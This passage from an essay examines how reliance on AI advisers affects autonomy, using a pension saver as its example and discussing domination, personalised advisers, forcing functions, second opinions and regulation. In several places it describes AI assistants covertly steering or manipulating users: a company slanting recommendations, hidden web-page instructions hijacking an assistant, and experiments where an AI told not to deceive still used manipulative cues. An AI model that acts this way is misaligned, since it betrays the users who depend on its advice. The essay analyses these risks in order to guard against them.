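Those other people may be losing skills too. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study in which finance professionals reported that, as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers, their financial data and how to work without AI. These are the professionals' own impressions, so the actual loss may be larger or smaller. If they are right, the saver's human adviser may be a weaker check on her assistant than he used to be.

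#### When the values change too

Buijsman and colleagues worry more about people's values than about their skills. They discuss a hiring manager who uses AI to narrow 250 applicants down to five or six. If the software is biased, she may act against her own commitment to fairness. She still has the commitment, so she will object to the bias if she learns about it. It would be worse if using the software for years weakened the commitment itself.

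They argue that a change in a person's values is her own only if she could, at least in principle, become aware of it. Otherwise she can't judge whether it fits with who she is. An AI system could cause many small shifts she is unaware of, and these might add up to values she never had a chance to accept or reject.

Suppose the saver wants security at 30. Whenever she asks about her pension, the assistant describes the options in terms of growth, and by 45 she wants growth. A risky, expensive fund may now fit her values quite well. Someone who measures her autonomy by how well her choices serve her present values would find nothing wrong.

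The evidence for this process is indirect. Buijsman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people classified medical images with help from a biased AI system and kept making more errors after the researchers removed it. They also cite the writing experiment by Jakesch and colleagues described earlier, in which only 10% of participants detected the assistant's slant when it matched their existing opinion, and 30% when it contradicted it. These results suggest that a system's bias can keep affecting people after they stop using it, and that they can fail to notice the bias. But neither experiment shows that anyone's deeper values changed, because one measured errors and the other measured an opinion about social media. The idea that the shifts build up over years is a hypothesis, as Buijsman and colleagues say.

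The awareness condition also has a problem, because ordinary life changes people's values without their noticing. A saver who marries a cautious man may become cautious herself and realize it only ten years later. Lang regards such gradual, unnoticed changes as authentic.

Buijsman and colleagues can reply that she was always able to notice. Her husband's caution was in plain view, and she could look back and see where hers came from. Whether influence by an assistant fails their condition depends on how broadly "in principle" is read. If it is enough that an engineer with access to the instructions could have told her, almost no change fails. To rule out much, the condition must require that she could find out with the information and help she is likely to have. A hidden slant would then often fail the condition, but an open one wouldn't.

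They also think that changed values are harder to repair than lost skills. A skill may come back when the person stops using the system. But a saver who learns at 45 that her assistant has been nudging her towards risk has to decide whether she still wants security using preferences that the nudging may have changed.

### Power that nobody uses

Philosophers who write about domination often use the example of a slave with a kind master. The master never gives an order, and the slave does as he likes, but only because the master lets him. The saver's case can be put in the same form:

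1. The company can change what her assistant recommends whenever it likes.
2. She couldn't detect the change, and she can't manage without the assistant.
3. Whoever holds that kind of power over someone dominates her, even without using it.

Dependence bears on the second premise. A retired actuary who trusts her assistant too readily could start checking it tomorrow, but a saver who can't read a fee table, or won't decide anything alone, doesn't have that option. On this view, the saver's lost skill matters even if the assistant is honest with her all her life.

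Sharma and colleagues would not count her as disempowered, because they define disempowerment by outcomes rather than capacities. If her beliefs are accurate and her actions fit her values, what the company could have done doesn't matter. They chose this definition partly because privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations, which can reveal power being used over a user but not power that goes unused.

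One objection is that the argument covers too many cases. A surgeon could harm an unconscious patient, and a bus driver could take his passengers to the wrong town. If these people dominate everyone they deal with, then describing reliance on AI as domination doesn't distinguish it from ordinary reliance on other people.

The reply is that domination requires power to interfere *at will*. The surgeon works in front of colleagues and may go to prison for deliberate harm, and the passengers would notice if they were taken to the wrong town. Such checks don't remove the power, but they make it risky to abuse. The checks are much weaker on a company that can slant a recommendation too slightly for anyone to prove. The degree of domination then depends on how likely the company is to get caught, what happens to it if it does, and how easily the saver can leave.

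Another objection, which is harder to answer, is that an unused power hasn't taken away any of the saver's autonomy. She has acted on her own reasons throughout, and a power she has never heard of cannot have affected them. The domination argument does identify a problem with her position, but the problem is that she lacks security. She stays autonomous as long as the company doesn't interfere with the assistant.

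The distinction between lost autonomy and domination affects what would count as evidence. Researchers could look for lost autonomy in the saver's beliefs, values and choices, but to find domination they would have to examine the company, including who can change the instructions and who would find out about a change.

#### Lang and Queloz on personalised advisers

Lang and Queloz have argued over whether better design can remove this power. Lang describes an adviser that keeps two models of its user, one of who she is and one of who she wants to be, and gives advice meant to bring the two closer together. Most of his paper is about what the adviser should do when she rejects that advice.

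For example, the saver has said for years that she wants a cautious pension, but one evening she says she wants everything in a fund promising 15% a year. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, or she may have changed her mind for good reasons. She may also be giving in to a temptation she will regret. Lang wants the adviser to ask questions until it can tell which of these is true. It should ask for stronger reasons when a change is sudden, large and poorly explained, but it shouldn't veto her decision.

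That habit would be useful if a seller had just left her house, but it also lets the adviser help decide which of her wishes are really hers. Lang admits that users might accept false claims about themselves because the machine seems to know them better than they do, and might then change to fit those claims. He thinks this is more likely for people who are isolated, or who consult the adviser constantly and trust it as Otto trusts his notebook.

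Queloz replied in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), which draws on the political theorist Judith Shklar's "liberalism of fear". Lang summarises this approach as the view that a liberal society should prioritise preventing the worst evils over achieving the greatest good. Here, Queloz wants to prevent anyone from using personalised advisers to manipulate people with less power.

He also doubts that the adviser and the user can reason as equals. In a dispute about what the saver really values, the adviser can tell her that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions, most of which she can't remember, and that today is an exception. Queloz accepts that the adviser may still be wrong, but thinks its superhuman recall gives it an authority she may struggle to resist.

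In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2026) responds to the worry about outside control by proposing that an adviser, once paired with its user, should take in only what she tells it and the data she gives it. Other people could then influence it only through the basic commitments that designers have to build in, such as rules of logic, standards of evidence and a theory of how values change. He suggests disclosing some of these to users.

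This would make the adviser more like Otto's notebook, but it would work badly in the pension case. An adviser that takes in nothing from outside can't look up a fund's current fees. The saver would have to give it the documents herself, and she might include the seller's brochure. Lang's adviser also starts out as an ordinary language model, so whoever trained it could have trained it to favor certain funds before she used it.

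Lang concedes that it would be tricky to verify that a company had followed his blueprint, but he treats this as a separate matter. Verification is central to the question of domination, however, because a company that could secretly break its promise to accept no outside influence still has the power that worries Queloz.

Lang's other reply is more persuasive. He agrees that the 132 occasions would be hard to resist, and says they should be. Strong evidence doesn't become manipulation just because a machine presents it. The saver would be right to take the same evidence seriously if 30 close friends and relatives gave it to her, or if she found the same pattern in her own diaries.

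But the friends are 30 separate sources, and the adviser is one. Let *p* be the chance that the adviser is dishonest and would claim to have found such a pattern whatever the truth was, and assume that an honest adviser would claim it only if it was right. However many occasions it cites, its claim should multiply the saver's odds that it is right by no more than

1/*p*.

Suppose she starts out 90% sure that she has really changed her mind, so the odds that the adviser is right are 1 to 9. If there is a 5% chance that the adviser is dishonest, its evidence multiplies those odds by 20, which raises the probability that it is right to about 69%. Evidence from three friends instead of the adviser, each with an independent 5% chance of being dishonest, would raise it to 99.9%. If the adviser cited 1,000 occasions instead of 132, the probability would still be about 69%, because a dishonest adviser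 could make up 1,000 just as easily.

The diary also differs from the adviser in that the saver can read all of it. Even if all 132 occasions are real, the adviser may have left out 268 others on which she wanted more risk, and she could find those in her diary. Lang is right that overwhelming evidence should be hard to resist, but the saver needs some access to the record to tell whether the evidence is overwhelming.

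Queloz and Lang also disagree about politics. Queloz worries that a personalised adviser will turn shared problems into projects of self-improvement. The saver's adviser might help her become more patient and better at reading contracts, for instance, but never suggest that voters could change high commissions. Lang replies that this depends on the user, since the adviser would help a person with political aims pursue them, and that an adviser that pushed political beliefs on her would no longer be personalised.

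That leaves out people who haven't yet thought of their problem as political. An adviser that works only from the saver's existing aims may never raise that possibility with her. But an adviser that decided which causes she should care about would have the kind of influence Queloz fears.

Queloz and Lang end up closer than they first appear. In his commentary, Queloz proposes that avoiding domination should take priority, that the public should be able to contest the norms advisers follow, and that some civic burdens should not be treated as personal ones. Lang accepts the first two proposals, though he has reservations about how much "democratic control" Queloz has in mind.

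### Where the verdicts differ for the saver

On all four views, an assistant wrongs the saver if it secretly steers her into a bad fund. The views differ on cases where nothing has visibly gone wrong.

| The saver's situation | Augmentation | Part of the thinker | Ordinary expertise | Domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest assistant, and she could manage without it | More autonomous | Her own thinking, extended | No loss | Little, since she can leave |
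| Honest assistant, and she can't manage without it | More autonomous | Her own thinking, but others can alter it | No loss while the assistant is dependable | The company dominates her |
| A seller arrives when she has no assistant | Has lost the gain, and may do worse than if she had kept the skill | Has lost part of her thinking | Disempowered if she needed the lost skill | The company's power doesn't explain the harm |
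| The assistant has changed her values without her noticing | No loss by her present values | Someone may have altered her own thinking | Her values may no longer be authentic | The company has power over her aims too |
| The assistant steers her into a bad fund | Less autonomous | Someone has tampered with her thinking | False beliefs and a bad choice | The company has used its power |

The second row describes the saver who retires happily after thirty years. The expertise view seems right that her dependence did not by itself make her less self-governing, because her beliefs were accurate and her choices served her own values. The domination view explains why she was still in a worse position than someone with the same pension who could have chosen it without help.

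Suppose two sisters put their pensions in the same low-fee fund on the advice of the same honest assistant. One can still read a fee table, though she never does, and the other has forgotten how. As long as the assistant stays honest, this difference doesn't affect their pensions. But if the company sells the assistant to an owner who takes commission, the first sister can check the next recommendation herself once she hears of the sale. The second can't tell whether the advice has changed, even if she hears of the sale too.

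## Designs and rules meant to keep the protection without the dependence

The sister who can still read a fee table is better placed if the company is sold, provided she actually reads the table. Some remedies try to preserve and exercise that kind of skill, while others try to limit what the company can do to either sister. An ideal remedy would help the saver against the seller, leave her able to deal with him when she doesn't have her assistant, and stop the company from steering her. None of the remedies below does all three, and some reduce one problem by making another worse.

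### Answering before seeing the advice

An assistant can hold back its answer until the user has given her own. This is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think before they can continue. Hospitals and airlines used others, such as checklists, long before chatbots existed.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several designs for an AI adviser. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they got a suggestion and an explanation straight away, but they disliked the designs that worked best. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues call this trade-off a central challenge in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*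 (2026) also notes that measures against over-reliance often reduce usability and satisfaction.

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether a short prompt could achieve the same thing with less annoyance. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing projects, three of which contained planted errors. Before the final review, one group looked for hidden assumptions in the plan, another thought about what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no prompt.

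The people who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and significantly less often than those who answered what-if questions (p = 0.008). But they did not differ significantly from people who got no prompt, the comparison that matters to a developer deciding whether to add a prompt. They were also the most accurate group in the raw scores, but the least accurate after adjustment for differences between people and tasks. Their adjusted odds of making a correct judgement were less than half those of people who got no prompt. Participants rated the double prompt as the most helpful, although it worked no better than the others.

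When people have access to AI also matters. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to read documents of varying reliability and write an essay defending a decision about civic life. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes and could use a language model for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it, or none of it.

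With 10 minutes, people who had the model from the start wrote better essays. With 30 minutes, people who started alone tended to write better ones, though the researchers call this difference a trend in one place and an impairment in another. People who started alone also remembered more of the documents. They gained a lot from the extra 20 minutes, while people who had the model from the start gained little. People who never had the model showed the same pattern as those who got it late, so the benefit may have come from starting alone rather than from the AI's late help.

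If the saver has a free afternoon, she should probably compare the funds herself before asking her assistant, but she should ask at once if the seller has given her ten minutes to decide. An interface that always made her answer first would delay help when the seller was rushing her. She may not be able to tell which order suits her, because Zhi and colleagues found that people's ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the groups.

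Answering first might also limit the controller's influence, since the saver would have her own view to compare with a slanted recommendation. The effect depends on how firmly she holds that view. In the earlier experiments on wrong advice, people easily gave up answers they were unsure of, and a saver who has just guessed between two funds will be unsure of hers.

### Asking questions instead of giving answers

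An assistant can also help people reason without telling them what to conclude. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) describes an assistant built for students investigating climate change. It prompted them for evidence, raised counter-arguments they had missed and had them compare options against stated criteria, but would not make the decision for them. The researchers also counted how often students checked the AI's claims against the sources provided, which is a more direct measure than asking them afterwards.

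A pension assistant built this way might ask the saver what each fund charges and what that would come to over thirty years. Working it out herself gives her practice for when the seller calls. Some evidence supports this approach. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) cites an experiment in which people spotted logically flawed statements more accurately when AI feedback came as questions than when it came as explanations. In the month-long news study, guiding questions correlated weakly with better unaided judgement, and the mathematics tutor that gave hints avoided the harm caused by ready answers.

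*Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a pilot in which 14 students used a questioning AI in a university course on research methods and statistics. They improved in the course material and in using AI, but not on a standard test of critical thinking. Their understanding of how AI systems can influence what people believe and do also did not improve. That is the most relevant outcome for the saver. Most students used the AI to confirm what they already thought. A pilot this small could have missed a real benefit, but it does show that people can turn a questioning assistant into one that agrees with them.

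Questions can also be irritating. *Critical Inker* (2026) presents a prototype that maps the argument in a user's draft and asks about its weak points. One user said it made them want to think for themselves, but it sometimes asked about points users felt they had already addressed. Its check of whether an argument was valid was right 87% of the time, so about one verdict in eight was wrong and could lead someone to revise sound reasoning.

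Having an assistant ask questions instead of giving advice does little to limit a dishonest operator, who can steer users through the choice of questions. An assistant designed to push a saver into an expensive fund could ask whether she has thought about inflation, whether she can afford to be so cautious, and how she would feel if her sister retired richer. Each question is reasonable, so to detect the manipulation she would have to notice that the assistant never asked about fees.

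### Warnings, separate roles and practice

Buijsman and colleagues propose several design patterns for keeping people competent. One is to build in what philosophers call defeaters, information that gives a person reason to doubt a conclusion. For example, software could warn users when a question is unlike anything in the AI's training data, since AI systems are generally less reliable on such questions. It could also point out facts that the AI can't take into account. They give the example of NarxCare, which screens patients' purchases for signs of opioid addiction and can count painkillers someone bought for a pet. A supporting system could flag prescriptions from vets.

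The assistant might usefully warn the saver that it is relying on the fund company's own brochure because the fund launched last month and has no independent reviews. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a related design, in which the system explains the alternatives whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. Both designs need a trustworthy signal of when the AI might be wrong, and a language model's confidence is a poor signal.

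A warning may also change what people think without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matched each claim in an AI's answer to the evidence for it in research papers. People trusted the model less when they used the interface, but they changed little of its text. The researchers suggest that learning a new interface may have used up the time and attention people needed for editing.

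Another design gives the person and the AI separate jobs. Buijsman and colleagues argue that people do badly when their main role is to catch an AI's mistakes, because the mistakes are rare and hard to see. They cite a study in which consultants' problem-solving was 23% worse when a language model wrote the first draft of their report. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, by contrast, one radiologist and one AI system examined the scans independently, and a patient went for further tests if either found something suspicious. This arrangement found more cancers than the usual pair of radiologists, and the radiologist kept practising the whole task.

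The saver and her assistant could work the same way. In the invented example from the start, she picks the better of two funds 60% of the time and the assistant 80%. If they choose separately and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong only 8% of the time (0.4 × 0.2). They will disagree 44% of the time, and she will then have to look further or ask somebody, which is reasonable for a pension but too much work for a phone case.

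Where people and AI have to share a task, Buijsman and colleagues recommend regular practice without the AI, as pilots and doctors already train to keep up their skills. The saver might review her pension alone every January before letting the assistant comment. Of these designs, this one prepares her most directly for the seller at the door, and the skill would also help her check a dishonest assistant. But nobody has worked out how often she would need to practice, and Buijsman and colleagues know of no evidence on whether such training helps people notice when an AI is failing.

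Their last pattern, positive friction, slows people down so they can reflect on their values. An assistant might remind the saver that she wanted security at 30 and ask whether she still does. They accept that evidence for both friction and defeaters is still lacking. A controller who wants to steer her could also leave out the reminders and switch off the warnings, so these limit the controller only if someone else supplies them.

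### A second opinion from a separate controller

If the saver asks a second assistant, run by a different company, one company can no longer steer her unnoticed. Suppose each company has a 1% chance of being dishonest. If those chances are independent, the chance that both are dishonest is one in 10,000. Two dishonest companies would also have to favor the same fund, or the saver would see their assistants disagree.

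Honest mistakes work in much the same way, except that they are less likely to be independent. Let *m* be the chance that each assistant picks the worse of two funds, and *r* the correlation between their mistakes, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together). The chance that both are wrong is

*m*² + *rm*(1 − *m*).

| Correlation between mistakes, when each assistant is wrong 10% of the time | Both wrong | They disagree | Wrong when they agree |
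|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% |

As the correlation rises, the assistants disagree less often, so they look more trustworthy while giving less protection. A saver who judged them by how often they agreed would prefer the pair in the bottom row, where the second opinion adds no protection.

Several things could raise the correlation. Two products with different names may run on the same developer's model. Models from different developers draw on much of the same web text, so a false claim about a fund's fees could cause errors in all of them, and a seller could publish such claims on purpose. A fund company could also pay for placement in both assistants. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly warn that organizations using the same AI system share its weaknesses and can fail together.

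A useful second opinion therefore needs a different owner, a different source of income and, if possible, different evidence. The fund's official fee document, or a human adviser who hasn't consulted the same model, may be more useful than a third chatbot. The saver should also ask the second assistant her original question, because if she pastes in the first assistant's recommendation and asks whether it sounds right, the second may just agree with it.

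The experiment with AI wardens is the closest test on people, but the researchers controlled both models and didn't test a warden with a hidden aim. A second assistant also doesn't help the saver when she has no assistant at all. If two assistants disagree, she learns that something is wrong but not which one to believe, so she still needs some skill or a person to ask.

### A model that copies its user

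In the 2026 proposal *Guardian Angels*, Gwern argues that commercial chatbots serve the companies that own them, and that people should have models that emulate them instead. Gwern's great-aunt got so many scam calls that she no longer trusted herself on the phone. She let her voicemail fill up on purpose and had her daughter screen everything. Gwern expects that most of us will need that kind of screening within a few years, as AI-written scams improve.

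Gwern's proposed "guardian angel" would be a language model trained on one person's emails, chats and other writing until it could predict what she would say and choose. Most assistants have fixed weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and rely only on saved notes for information about a user. The guardian angel would keep updating its weights during use. When its predictions of what she wanted were uncertain, it would send her a question and train on her answer. She would get many questions at first and later only a few hard ones a day. The model would also screen her messages for attempts to manipulate her. Gwern sets three principles for it: it must amplify its user and not replace her, nobody else may use it to steer her, and it should help her develop her own ideals.

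Gwern also speculates that such a model would be harder to hijack. An ordinary assistant serves anyone, so it can mistake a hidden instruction in a web page for a legitimate request. A model that acted as the saver would have no more reason to obey a stranger's email than she does. But fraudsters do deceive people by email, and an attacker could deceive the model by posing as the saver's sister or giving it false evidence about what she wants. Because the model keeps learning, a successful lie might also affect its later behavior.

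The personal model might also be weaker than the systems attacking it. Gwern's planned prototype would have fewer than 100 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models. Gwern is counting on regular upgrades and on an advantage for defenders. The warden study gives some support, since weak wardens did nearly as well as strong ones in its simulated conversations. Cost is a more immediate problem. Gwern tells designers to aim for a system that costs more than $1,000 a month, expecting executives and researchers to buy it first and cheaper versions to follow. At that price, many savers would pay more for the guardian angel than they would lose to the seller.

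A faithful copy would also reproduce its user's mistakes. If the saver believes her expensive fund is cheap, her copy will repeat the error, and may discard the consumer group's letter because she would have. Gwern wants the model to match its user's outputs "but with higher quality", so somebody has to decide which of her habits are errors and which are preferences. The principle about developing one's ideals calls for her to grow, but doesn't specify who chooses the direction. Lang's adviser has the same problem.

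*screencasts could be scalable data evals for single user*, a draft response to Gwern, deals with people who haven't written much. It suggests testing whether a model can predict a user's reactions to ten posts from a browsing session it hasn't seen. That would measure how well the model has learned the user's habits. A model that predicted the user's clicks perfectly might have learned which headlines frighten them, which would make it useful to a seller.

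Security and control depend largely on where the model runs. Gwern thinks most people won't want to maintain their own servers, and favors tamper-proof machines in a data center, with encrypted connections and a way for users to check what software is running. That would make secret changes harder but, as with Lang's adviser, it wouldn't reveal a bias already trained into the model. Gwern has also founded a startup to build guardian angels, and suggests giving founders most of the votes in such a company to protect its mission, which would leave users dependent on a small group of people staying loyal.

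The proposal helps the saver at her front door the least. Her model would handle everyday decisions and leave her the large questions about what is worth doing, so she would rarely read a fee table. In summer 2026, Gwern was exploring a prototype based on about a gigabyte of his own text, so no results yet show whether such a model protects anyone.

### Standards for how an assistant advises

Developers can write rules of conduct and train their assistants to follow them. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) offers draft text for such rules. It describes the assistant as an adviser who doesn't make the decision. Under this draft, the assistant should ask questions when it lacks context, suggest options the user hasn't considered, and point out when a decision is important enough to need more time or other people. When it disagrees, it should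 briefly say so and then normally help anyway.

These habits would help the saver when a seller says his offer ends tonight. The assistant would point out that she is about to make a thirty-year decision in one evening and ask who else she could talk to. Forethought's author compared the draft with responses from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in four invented situations, and found that they often went straight into detailed analysis without asking whether the user was approaching the decision the right way. The author spent a couple of days on this and calls the conclusions very tentative. Nobody has tested whether people decide better with an assistant that follows the draft.

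A riskier part of the draft allows the assistant to have its own view of what is good for society and to raise it when the stakes are high. In one example, a senator's aide asks which health bills to prioritize, and the assistant recommends some that fit the senator's aims. It separately mentions that a pandemic preparedness bill could matter enormously, though it won't win votes. The aide is free to ignore this because the assistant says openly that it is a separate point. But whoever trains the assistant still chooses which causes it treats as important, and could reach millions of aides, voters and savers through it.

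The draft also suggests asking whether the user would thank the assistant for a challenge "either now or in hindsight". Users' ratings of Claude conversations suggest that the user's immediate reaction is a poor test, because people often approve of replies that may harm them. Hindsight is a better test, but it comes late when the decision is about a pension.

Developers have adopted some similar rules. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 tells it to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should treat that as a warning sign. The constitution allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, so Claude can write code for someone who doesn't want to learn programming. Businesses that build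 on Claude may restrict what it does but may not turn it against their own users. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid the assistant from steering users towards an agenda of its own, including by selective emphasis or by leaving out relevant facts.

These rules protect the saver from a bank or advertiser that wants to misuse the assistant, if the models follow them. They don't constrain an intruder, and the developer can drop them. Models also don't always follow the rules they are given. In the Google DeepMind experiments, even the AI told not to deceive anyone sometimes used manipulative cues.

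The standards are also vague about skill. A saver might endorse relying on her assistant for pensions when she is 30 and regret it when the company is sold. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) takes a more active approach. It proposes, as rough ideas for discussion, personalised learning systems for people who want to understand a subject and recommendation systems designed around what users endorse in the long run.

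### What the law forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulation by AI outright. To show that an assistant broke the ban by steering a saver, a regulator would have to establish that:

- it used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- these had the aim or effect of materially distorting her behaviour, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision
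- she made a decision she would not otherwise have made
- this caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her, someone else or a group.

A separate ban covers AI that exploits people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, and it also requires material distortion of their behavior and significant harm. The largest fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The bans apply to both a seller's chatbot and the saver's own assistant.

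The Act's requirement of significant harm leaves room for slightly biased advice. Suppose an assistant steers a saver with £20,000 into a fund that costs 0.1 percentage points more a year. If both funds grow at 5% before fees, she will have about £2,400, or 2.8%, less after thirty years. A regulator might not call that significant. A million such savers would lose £2.4 billion in total, and the Act counts harm to groups, but the regulator would still have to prove that the technique was manipulative and changed people's decisions. The Act's preamble also states that common, legitimate advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

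Advertising rules require less proof, because they mandate disclosure whether or not anyone is harmed. EU consumer law treats hiding a message's commercial purpose as misleading, and requires traders to disclose clearly any paid ads or payments for higher ranking in search results. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against ads that mislead people about whether they are ads. These rules work quite well for a labelled ad box beside an answer, but are harder to apply to a conversation in which a sponsor has influenced the order in which funds are listed or the adjectives that describe them.

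Some legal scholars want companies to owe their users a duty of loyalty, as lawyers and trustees do to the people they serve. Jack Balkin has argued for treating companies that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries". Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have argued for a duty not to use data or design technology against the interests of people who trust them. Such a duty would prohibit a company from having its assistant put the company's own fund first for the company's benefit, even if the recommendation contained no lie and each loss was small. Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company's directors also owe duties to shareholders, who profit when users spend more. For assistants in general, a duty of loyalty is still mainly a proposal. It would also do little to improve people's unassisted judgement, since a loyal adviser doesn't have to teach her client anything.

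All these rules depend on somebody catching the company. In the earlier example, it gained £1,000 by steering a saver and had a 10% chance of losing £3,000 in future subscriptions. A fine *F* for each saver changes the test, so that steering pays only if

*G* > *d*(*V* + *F*).

The fine would have to exceed £7,000 per saver to make honesty more profitable than dishonesty, or £97,000 if the chance of being caught is only 1%. Regulators could raise that chance by having outside auditors ask an assistant thousands of pension questions and compare its recommendations with the funds' fees.

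Rules could also remove the gain from slanting answers, *G*. Since the end of 2012, Britain has banned financial advisers from taking commission from the companies whose investments they recommend to ordinary customers. A similar ban for AI assistants would not require anyone to work out whether a particular answer was slanted. It would still need enforcement against hidden payments, and a company could still favor funds it owned.

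Cooling-off rights, though not specific to AI, help people who face a seller at the door without their assistant. British savers can generally cancel a new personal pension within 30 days, so a saver who signs without her assistant has a month to show it the contract. But she has to think of doing so, and if the seller has convinced her, she will see no reason to.

### Choosing a combination

| Remedy | Against the seller, with the assistant | When the assistant is missing | Against the controller | Tests on people |
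|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first | Helps if she has time | May help | May help if she trusts her own view | Several, with mixed results |
| Questions instead of answers | Probably helps | Promising | Little help | Yes, but few on lasting skill |
| Reliability warnings | May help | No help | Only if someone else supplies them | Few |
| Practice without AI | Little direct help | Most direct help | Helps her check | Not against manipulators |
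| Separate second opinion | Helps | No help | Helps if control is truly separate | A related test, the warden |
| Model that copies its user | Untested | May make things worse | Helps if users can verify it | None |
| Conduct standards | Probably help | Little help | Limit businesses more than developers | None of Forethought's draft |
| Law | Bans serious AI manipulation | Cooling-off rights help | Depends on detection | In force in part, effect on steering unmeasured |

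A second opinion does more to restrain whoever controls the assistant than the remedies that help most when the assistant is missing, but it helps less in that situation. The saver could easily combine them for the few decisions that could cost her a lot. She could compare the funds on her own, then ask two assistants whose owners earn nothing from her choice, and sign nothing on the day a seller visits. She can let one assistant handle her other decisions.

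It is difficult to get people to use safeguards that require effort. Forcing functions, which make users think first, annoy them, and practice takes time. A company that sells advertising also has little reason to send its users to a rival for a second opinion. A commission ban requires no effort from savers, and a cooling-off period requires it only from those who want to cancel, so both also protect people who would never turn on a forcing function.
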